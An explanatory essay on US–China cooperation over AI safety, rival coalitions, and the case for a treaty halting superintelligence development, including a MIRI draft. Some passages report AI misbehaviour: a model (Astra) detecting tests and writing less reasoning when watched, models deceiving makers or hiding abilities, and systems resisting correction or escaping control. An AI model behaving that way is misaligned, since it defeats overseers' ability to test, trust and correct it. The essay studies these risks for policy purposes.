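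Both countries wanted tests before and after release, but they tested for different things. A Chinese state-linked institute's safety tests treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what that person could find online. A model that refuses to name a poison might pass the Chinese test but still fail the American one because it helps an attacker fix a failed experiment.

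The findings reflect the situation in early 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and the study relied heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues also did not formally measure how consistently different readers sorted the passages. Chinese interest in advanced risks has grown since the study. According to Jewish World Review, the research group Concordia AI found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

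Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests for national security dangers and ways to stop non-state actors from stealing model weights. They would leave ordinary product safety to standards bodies. They acknowledge that a subject on which there is agreement is not necessarily the most valuable one to discuss.

### Which research rivals can safely share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask what a country could lose by working with a rival on AI safety. They identify four risks:

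1. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
2. It could help the rival catch up or move ahead.
3. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology. For example, a study of how AI might attack a country's networks may require a detailed description of those networks.
4. It could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by planting a hidden flaw (a backdoor) in shared software.

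They then compare four areas of research. The table condenses their reasoning.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help to the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely in most cases | Small if both sides know what they are checking | Possible, especially about chips and data center security | A backdoor could let a rival fake compliance |
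| Shared protocols | Very small | Very small | Small if they avoid security details | Little direct risk, but states may bend standards in their own favor |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, since safety tools have other uses | Possible, but partners might notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Considerable, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations (tests of models) | Mostly indirect, as developers chase scores | Serious for tests of dangerous abilities | Serious for subjects such as hacking | Depends on access to models and testing systems |

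Verification methods are well suited to US–China cooperation because they confirm existing claims. For example, a way to prove how much computing a training run used would not make the next model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with certified cameras of an agreed resolution. To guard against backdoors, they suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws. If the two countries develop a method jointly, each is also more likely to trust it.

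Protocols are written procedures and standards, and they carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. They could cover when a model is too dangerous to release, how to protect weights from theft, and what counts as an AI incident. An agreed definition of an incident would fill a gap in the channel that Trump and Xi announced.

Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing center, is riskier because people can use it for almost anything. Tests of models are difficult because testers look for ways to get better answers from a model to find out the most it can do, and those techniques can also make models more useful to others. Telling models to "think step by step" began as one such technique and improved performance on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

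This is awkward for the official dialogue, which Bessent expects to include an exchange of testing methods. The two governments could reduce the risk by keeping their hardest tests to themselves and discussing procedures instead, such as when to test and who should see the results. They could also share tests for bias or false information, which reveal fewer secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues rank the areas by risk and leave the benefits for later research, so "best" here means safest. Protocols rank well partly because they contain little that is new. Verification is more interesting because it combines fairly low risk with a large possible benefit. Many limits on AI would be of little use if neither country could check them.

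Researchers already cooperate more than their governments do. American and Chinese scientists write papers together more often than scientists from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University that has run for twelve rounds since 2019 and produced a joint glossary of AI terms. Private foundations fund it, which helped it survive quarrels between the governments. But no one is responsible for carrying its results into policy. For instance, there is no process for bringing the glossary into the work of the American standards agency.

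### Acting in parallel

Matt Sheehan's "parallel" approach would bring some of this exchange into government without requiring a bargain. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that each country should make its models safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two would then share warnings about new threats and methods for detecting and reducing them. The United States could offer its experience of testing frontier models, and China could explain how it runs compulsory registration and testing without, in Sheehan's view, greatly slowing its industry.

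Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, since nobody can measure safety and capability that precisely. The two can also improve together, as they did with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

Each side would also learn from the talks how seriously the other takes the danger. Without that information, leaders may assume that their rival is ignoring safety to win the race. Sheehan argues that a long technical conversation reveals whether Chinese officials have thought hard about a risk, so Americans need not take their assurances on trust. This is a reasonable test of understanding, but it can't show whether a government will delay a powerful model when delay would hurt its interests. Officials who learned that their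 rival was careless might also race harder.

Whether parallel action counts as cooperation depends on the definition. Bucknall and colleagues would include it, because their definition covers pursuing common goals independently as well as joint work. Robert Keohane used a stricter definition in his 1984 book *After Hegemony*, in which states cooperate when they adjust their policies to one another. He used "harmony" for cases where each state does what it wanted to do anyway and the other happens to benefit.

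By Keohane's definition, the recent American and Chinese restrictions on AI models that can hack are at most harmony. An exchange of testing methods would be cooperation, because each government would give its rival something it could have kept. The exchange might also add some depth. If Chinese engineers learned an American method for spotting a model that hides its abilities, and then held back a model they would otherwise have released, the talks would have changed China's behavior without any promise. But parallel action can't solve a problem where each country would slow down only if the other did. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough.

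There is a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology without negotiating something in return. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

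AI safety methods are often harder than nuclear weapon locks to separate from the technology they protect. The closest equivalent to a lock may be the filter that Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency developed to detect dangerous nuclear questions. They are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A Chinese company could use such a filter on a model it ran itself, if Washington judged the method safe to share. But a criminal who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter, whereas a Soviet commander had good reason to leave a lock in place.

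In the Joint Verification Experiment, also during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to check nuclear limits, which helped arms control agreements to progress. This joint work went further than parallel action and is a better model for the verification research that Bucknall and colleagues favor. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any limit on AI development that such research could check, but they could begin with a small experiment, such as proving to each other how much computing a harmless training run used. If they later wanted a limit, they would already have a method that both had tested.

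## Coalitions that leave out one of the two powers

A joint experiment of that kind would need both governments, but most international groups that work on AI include only one. Such a group's effect on the other power depends largely on what its members can withhold.

### How a club holds together

The economist James Buchanan set out the basic logic in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). A swimming pool costs each family less as more families share it, but every new family makes it more crowded. The club should stop growing when the crowding from one more family outweighs the saving. This works only if the club can keep out people who haven't paid.

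William Nordhaus applied the idea to cutting carbon emissions, where no one can exclude countries that don't contribute from the benefits. *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposed that a group of countries adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. Members could then withhold tariff-free trade from countries that didn't join.

Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions and found that clubs with stricter rules needed heavier penalties for staying out. Without a tariff on nonmembers, no stable club cut emissions by much. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff left some regions out, because joining would have cost them more than the tariff did.

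The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose ten countries consider a safety rule. Each country that follows it gives up benefits worth 3 and lowers the danger to each of the ten, itself included, by an amount worth 1. If all ten follow it, each gains 10 and gives up 3. But any one of them could drop out, keep the 3 and lose only 1, so the rule collapses unless the others withhold something worth more than 2 from a country that leaves. If China had to give up 8 to follow the rule, the others would have to withhold something worth more than 7 from it if it left.

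Two features of Nordhaus's plan are hard to copy. First, it included changes to trade law that would forbid retaliation, whereas China can retaliate against a penalty by cutting off minerals. Second, any country could escape the tariff by adopting the carbon price, so outsiders had a reason to adopt it. A club that would exclude China whatever it did may still weaken China, but it gives Beijing no reason to follow the club's rules.

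### What an AI club can withhold

| Good | Can members keep it from outsiders? |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Mostly, though outsiders can smuggle them or rent computing power abroad |
| Access to closed frontier models | Yes, within hours, though rivals can copy some abilities through distillation |
| Test methods and results | Yes, until someone publishes them |
| Open-weight models | Not after release |
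| A lower risk of catastrophe | No |

If American companies made their models less likely to escape control, people in China would be safer too, even if China did nothing. Coalition members can withhold test results from China, but they often shouldn't want to. If a test shows that a common training method produces models that deceive their makers, every country benefits when Chinese developers find out.

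Withholding model access is a powerful form of leverage, but Washington has used it against allies, as it did with the June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. President Emmanuel Macron of France responded that nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

Britain had a similar experience in September, when the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold unreleased models until American authorities had judged them secure. That shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing such models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Washington restored the institute's access in October. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country relying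 on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The groups that exist

| Group | Members | Purpose | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | The United States and nine others at its start; not China | Better ways to test models | Joint testing exercises |
| Pax Silica | The United States and 24 others by August 2026; not China | Secure supply chains for AI | Nonbinding declarations, with working groups planned |
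| US-led standards coalition | Democratic countries, as proposed | Safety standards tied to model access | None; still a proposal |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and 28 others; not the United States | AI cooperation and global governance | A founding agreement |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Signatories include the United States, the EU and Britain; not China | Protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A binding text, not in force at the end of 2025 |

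The network of safety institutes began with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Its members have tested the same models together to see where their methods give different results. These tests have included AI agents and languages other than English. In late 2025 Werbach wrote that the Trump administration had narrowed this work to cybersecurity and alignment (making systems do what their makers intend). That December the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

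Some of the closest cooperation now happens between pairs of members. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an agreement between their institutes. The agreement provides for regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

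Pax Silica, which covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, has grown the fastest of these coalitions. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration's Pax Silica agreement* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs it, calls it a "coalition of capabilities" whose membership depends on each country's industrial strengths. Helberg wanted something more agile than the G7 or G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026).

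The members promise little in return. According to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, the declaration does not bind them as a treaty would, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, takes part without having signed it. A separate statement on AI, which 35 countries had signed by June, favors growth over strict regulation. Helberg said at its launch that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

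On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed another declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology. They plan working groups on five subjects, including supply chains and AI security, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The next day, Washington issued the chip rule, which requires licenses for advanced chips bound for two of those partners, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Membership evidently doesn't guarantee a supply of chips, which many members presumably joined to get.

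Pax Silica has valuable things to withhold but asks for almost nothing on safety. The coalition that AI executives proposed at the G7 summit in France on 17 June 2026 would have combined benefits it could withhold with safety requirements. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that setting standards could be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). This is close to Nordhaus's design, with model access in place of tariff-free trade.

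The executives differed on what the coalition should do. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a forum to set globally accepted testing standards, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted structured access to frontier models and a trade in chips that excluded China, according to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*. Altman's forum could in principle admit China later, but Amodei's proposal would deny China the strongest inducement to cooperate.

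Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the leaders made no binding commitments at the lunch. They did discuss giving "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to American models for cyber defense. Trump has since rejected executives' calls for a coordinated global approach to regulation, and no such coalition appears to exist as of early December.

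China's group has a more formal structure. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. The organization's stated aims are broad, and it has not publicly set rules for frontier models. Its main appeal to poorer members is probably access to technology and training. China could withhold these from outsiders, but the open-weight models that many of these members already use are available to everyone.

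The Council of Europe, a human rights organization larger than the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the Biden administration signed at once. The convention requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, but it exempts national security and gives governments leeway in how they apply it to private companies. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. The United States has not ratified the convention, so it is not bound by the rules.

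Two UN bodies are open to both powers. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026 and lost by 117 votes to 2, although the panel includes both American and Chinese experts. The panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, on 21 September, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel can give the two governments a common account of the evidence, but neither body can make them act on it. According to Chatham House, the UN's search for consensus also tends to weaken whatever it negotiates.

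### Whether rival groups join up or harden

People who welcome many overlapping groups expect good rules to spread. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) compare these groups to the internet, where traffic takes another route if one fails. Several groups can try different rules at once, and the failure of one doesn't stop the rest. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded countries, with coalitions growing outward from a core. But they think limits on military AI must begin with the United States and China.

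Some evidence suggests that separate bodies are moving toward similar aims. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes a study of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO, the African Union and the G20. The bodies shared priorities such as accountability, data protection and security, but chose different methods. On transparency, for instance, Asia-Pacific economies in APEC stressed approval by human officials, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wanted governments to tell citizens when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov argues that countries could accept each other's methods if those methods protect people equally well.

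That could work for a chatbot that screens loan applications. But the nine bodies' agreement is weak evidence about frontier AI, because nearly every government favors accountability in general, and few of these documents would have required the United States or China to give up much. Many of the bodies also share members, so some of that agreement comes from counting the same governments more than once.

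Trade is a better precedent. Regional, bilateral and sectoral agreements eventually came together in the World Trade Organization (WTO), although Cihon and colleagues point out that this took decades. China applied to join the WTO's predecessor in 1986 and entered the WTO in 2001 after accepting extensive changes to its laws. It badly wanted the secure access to foreign markets that came with membership, and the existing members were willing to admit it. Today's American-led AI groups offer China neither membership nor a benefit it wants as much.

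The opposing view is that separate groups make forum shopping easier. A government that dislikes the rules in one body can take the subject to another or set up its own. Cihon and his co-authors cite intellectual property as an example. Rich countries resisted a UN trade body's attempts to deal with it, then moved it to the UN's intellectual property agency and later to the trade system, over poorer countries' objections. The United States has made most of the successful moves of this kind, because a powerful country can take others with it.

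Forum shopping can also restart a stalled negotiation. Campaigners against landmines left a UN forum that worked by consensus and got a treaty banning the weapons in 1997. But the United States and China never joined the treaty, and their absence would be a serious drawback in an AI agreement because they are the two countries that matter most in AI.

Many countries have so far not committed to a single bloc, which makes the blocs easier to escape. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and China's organization, and its government also endorsed a September 2026 call for international control of frontier AI. Indonesia has joined China's organization but not Pax Silica, though it has separate arrangements with American entities. Countries like these could carry ideas between the groups, and could also play the two sides against each other for cheaper chips and easier terms.

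### The two cybercrime conventions

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, has grown over a longer period. Its parties outlaw the same acts, such as breaking into a computer, and help one another collect evidence through 24-hour contact points. The United States ratified it in 2006, and by 2025 it had about 80 parties, including Japan, Brazil and Nigeria.

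Russia and China never joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Russia objected to a clause that lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another without that country's permission, as long as someone entitled to release the data consents. China complained that it had played no part in writing the text. Both wanted a UN treaty instead, and in 2019 the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60 to start work on one. The United States and EU member states voted against.

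The opponents took part in the negotiations anyway, and the General Assembly adopted the UN convention without a vote in December 2024. Many of its offenses and procedures closely follow Budapest's. It goes further in letting governments request electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which human rights groups fear will help governments pursue their critics. At the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, China, Russia, Britain and the European Union signed, but the United States did not. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

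Both sides of the argument can cite this history. The Budapest group wrote rules that a much larger group later borrowed for its own treaty, and countries such as Britain have now signed both treaties. But 25 years after the Budapest treaty opened, the United States had joined only that one and China had signed only the later one.

The Budapest Convention also had too little to withhold from countries that stayed out. Its main benefit is quick help from foreign police, which was never likely to persuade Russia to accept a clause it considered a breach of sovereignty. In Nordhaus's terms, Russia had more to lose by joining than by staying out.

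China's complaint about authorship is the part most relevant to AI. If American companies and their allies write the tests for frontier models, Beijing may reject them all, even those it agrees with, and write its own. Inviting Chinese experts to help draft the tests would slow the work but might avoid a second treaty twenty years later. The Carnegie Endowment praised Britain for including China in the 2023 Bletchley summit, arguing similarly that wider participation on some issues can temper rivalry.

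### What middle powers can do

Countries with some influence but far less AI capability than the United States and China have begun to organize without them. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 22 leaders endorsed, including those of Australia, Germany, Singapore and South Africa. The signatories want mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when models cross agreed capability thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

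France led a smaller effort on 9 November, the Paris Declaration on AI Safety, with Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft endorsed it, but the American government did not. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, the signatories plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format and early warnings of serious cyber and control incidents. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told the broadcaster that such promises would not work without regulators to follow up on them.

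A company that ignored either text would lose only some reputation. Middle powers could change that by writing the same testing requirement into law and banning the sale of untested models in their markets. A small country that did this alone might lose access to the models, but a company would be less willing to give up twenty countries, several of them rich. Canada has so far chosen otherwise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) reports that it has given up comprehensive AI legislation in favor of targeted laws, its own computing capacity and coalitions on single issues.

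Some middle powers also control parts of the supply chain. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, gives the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery, and argues that countries with different specialties should bargain together instead of each trying to build everything. But Liu notes that South Korea developed its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019. Threatening to cut off supplies may therefore be more useful than actually doing so.

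Middle powers may be most useful to US–China cooperation as hosts and drafters. They could propose a definition of an AI incident, or run a test that neither power would accept from the other. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the country as one of the "honest brokers", and Britain will make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Unlike most of the groups above, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But China might doubt Britain's neutrality because Britain depends on American models, and Britain could lose access to those models if it annoys Washington.

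Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 2 December that the next six months would be essential in showing whether the leading AI powers could agree on safety measures, according to ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026). Intruders, apparently using AI tools, had just stolen information from Canadian government networks. Carney acknowledged that the Trump administration viewed international coordination differently.

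Middle powers don't form a natural bloc. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* calls the response to Carney's January appeal for them to unite "distinctly patchy", and notes that countries such as Brazil and India see no reason for Canada to lead them. Michael Manulak of Carleton University argues that Carney's flexible coalitions depend on the leaders now in office and draw attention away from the UN. David Angell, a senior Canadian foreign affairs official, replied that the coalitions are a rapid response to a crisis and that "we don't have time", according to CityNews' *Critics warn UN is being sidelined as Carney pushes for 'flexible' coalitions* (2026).

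The agreement between the British and Canadian institutes suggests how such a coalition might last. The two governments first signed it in May 2024, under Rishi Sunak and Justin Trudeau, and renewed it under Burnham and Carney. The institutes were permanent, and their staff could continue the work when the politicians left.

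## The case for a comprehensive treaty

None of these coalitions would stop anyone from building a more powerful AI system, and neither would the understandings between Washington and Beijing. People who want a comprehensive treaty think this is a fatal gap. They reason as follows:

1. If anyone, anywhere, lost control of a superintelligent system, everyone would suffer.
2. Hotlines and rules about how to use AI leave the race to build such a system untouched.
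3. Neither the United States nor China can stop alone.
4. So only an agreement that covers AI development itself will remove the danger.

"Superintelligent" here means much better than people at every kind of thinking. The Trump administration's "super intelligence" is just a new name for AI.

### A danger that crosses borders

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, make this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They start with how companies make AI. Developers use an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to explain the model's choices or to set its goals by hand.

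A model may end up with goals its makers never intended. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable system could have reason to resist correction. If it could outthink everyone, it might well succeed. People could then die because they threatened it, or as a side effect of what it was doing.

The MIRI researchers cite a 2023 survey of people who had presented work at leading AI conferences. Asked what would happen if AI outperformed people at every task, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

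The best objection is that superintelligence is not coming. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. They expect AI to transform society over decades, with people still in control. If they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would do a lot of harm without preventing anything.

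Events in 2026 count against part of this view. The independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports the finding but notes that some skeptics attribute the speedup to the company's growing spending on computing. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks also wouldn't protect anyone from a system that escaped from a laboratory. There is a serious possibility that such a system would seize power, but fast progress doesn't prove that it would.

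### What hotlines leave alone

If superintelligent agents escaped human control, a warning through the incident channel or an emergency treaty signed after the disaster would probably come too late. A rule that humans must approve military strikes would not help either, because nobody would have ordered a strike.

Testing models before release looks more useful, but it gets harder as models improve. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the safety tests of OpenAI's Astra model. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. When it learned that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

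Narrow cooperation might still make the race safer without slowing it. If both countries shared methods for controlling AI, whichever built a superintelligence first would have a better chance of keeping control of it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recommends that both countries publish this research. It adds that the United States might gain by publishing even if China did not, because Chinese developers could build the methods into their open-weight models.

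Supporters of a comprehensive treaty reply that safety methods have to be ready in time. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He now thinks that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Sharing safety research is worthwhile either way, but it doesn't provide that time.

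### Why neither side stops alone

The MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Companies face similar pressure from one another. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security. But OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

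In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent people in every field. The two philosophers reach this conclusion even after granting, for the sake of argument, much of the view that a country should hurry to build AGI because the winner could dominate everyone else.

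Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that haste creates several independent catastrophic risks. Developers could lose control of an AGI, or a ruler could misuse one that worked as intended. A country that expected to lose the race might start a war to prevent it. Rapid change could break down one institution after another, or people could gradually hand over power to AI. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest.

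The table's middle column gives their illustration of how supporters of racing see the choice. In the last column, both countries also lose 1.5 points for each country that races, an invented penalty for making the world more dangerous.

| Choice | As supporters of racing see it | With the added danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 2.5, other −1.5 |
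| Both race | 2 each | −1 each |

In the middle column, a country does better by racing no matter what its rival does. With the added danger, it does better by matching its rival's choice to race or hold back. Washington should then hold back if it thinks Beijing is more likely than not to do the same. Each government would mainly need good evidence of the other's restraint, which verification is meant to provide.

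If the harm from racing rose above 2 points, holding back would be better whatever the rival did, and neither country would need a treaty. This is a problem for people who think the danger is extreme, because their view seems to imply that either country should stop on its own. They reply that one country racing is enough to cause the disaster, and a second adds little danger. A country that stopped alone would therefore give up the benefits of racing and still face most of the risk.

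The premise therefore holds, but in a weaker form than its supporters sometimes suggest. A country with a lead can slow down somewhat without losing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. But this argument supports using up only part of a lead, and a halt of many years would use up all of it.

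### From one limit to many

Even if these arguments are right, they may not establish the need for a comprehensive treaty. An agreement on AI development could consist of a single limit, such as a cap on training compute, just as the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty covered a single class of weapons.

The MIRI researchers reply that developers would get around any single limit. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, their proposed maximum. But if algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the estimate in the draft, the same chips could match that run's results in eight months after one year of improvement, and in less than three months after two. At the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, they would need only about three weeks after two years.

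A cap on computing needs limits on research, and inspectors can enforce neither without knowing where the chips are and how they are being used. The agreement expands to cover all of these because any gap would offer a way around the other restrictions. It is comprehensive only in that it covers AI development as a whole, and it would largely leave out deepfakes, job losses and the military use of existing models.

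The treaty would also need more than two members. The MIRI researchers think that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years.

### The MIRI draft

The draft, published in November 2025, is the most detailed proposal of this kind.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training new models | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; needs approval between 10²² and 10²⁴; free below that |
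| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Chips | Any group more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored site within 120 days |
| Moving chips | Needs 14 days' notice and approval |
| Research | Banned if it advances toward superintelligence or would undermine verification |
| Countries outside the agreement | No access to AI chips or the equipment to make them |

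Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and agree in writing before a medium-sized training run could start, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American company from training a model far smaller than today's best. The draft allows exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

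An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Enforcement would begin with export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt a project. The MIRI researchers don't specify these means, but they could presumably include cyberattacks or force. The council could not order action against the United States or China over that country's objection, so in practice each would have to enforce the agreement against the other.

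The MIRI researchers admit that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding obligations as concern grows. The halt, which might last decades, would end once researchers had spent years building a record of solving problems in controlling AI.

### How well the draft would work

Inspectors might miss a small hidden site, but open defiance is a bigger worry because the chips would still exist. A country that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days at the speed the MIRI researchers assume for these chips. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen that time to a decade or more, but the MIRI researchers chose a milder plan that lets people keep using existing AI and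 relies on other countries being willing to intervene quickly.

The draft may also be out of date. Its limits apply mainly to training, and the MIRI researchers warned that governments would have to control the running of models too once a model could substantially automate AI research. Ten months later, Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If existing models already contribute that much to AI research, a cap on new training would leave one of the main sources of progress unrestricted.

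Either country could complain that the draft favors the other. American companies could keep using their best current models, while Chinese companies could not legally train equivalents unless they used far less computing power. But the United States would lose the chance to extend its lead, which the MIRI researchers list as a drawback. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that America and its allies must stay ahead because AI will soon be powerful enough to enable repression on an unprecedented scale. Other countries would have to accept rules made by a council of the United States and China, unless those two chose to admit them to it.

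The agreement would also give governments new powers to track chips and monitor researchers. The MIRI researchers concede that a government could abuse these powers but think the present course is worse, since control of a superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a superintelligence soon, but it is less persuasive to others because the monitoring would begin immediately. In China, the draft's safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and transparency, would depend on courts and a press that the government largely controls.

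The world could lose enormous benefits under the draft. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The draft would allow existing models, which might find some of those cures, but it would prevent the more capable general models that might find the others.

How long a halt can be justified depends heavily on the risk. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, but that building it now carries a 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. A halt that removed the whole risk would save 820 million lives on average, but each year of delay would mean 30 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. The halt would therefore be justified for up to about 27 years. At a 1% risk, the limit would be less than three years. These numbers are invented, and the calculation includes only people alive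 today. Including future generations would justify a much longer halt.

### Pacing and agreed brakes

Other proposals would restrain frontier development without a general halt. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that eventually had more than 1,300 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan defend preparing this option now because little would be lost if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Their organization, the Institute for Progress, wants the US and China to use their dialogue to write guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance.

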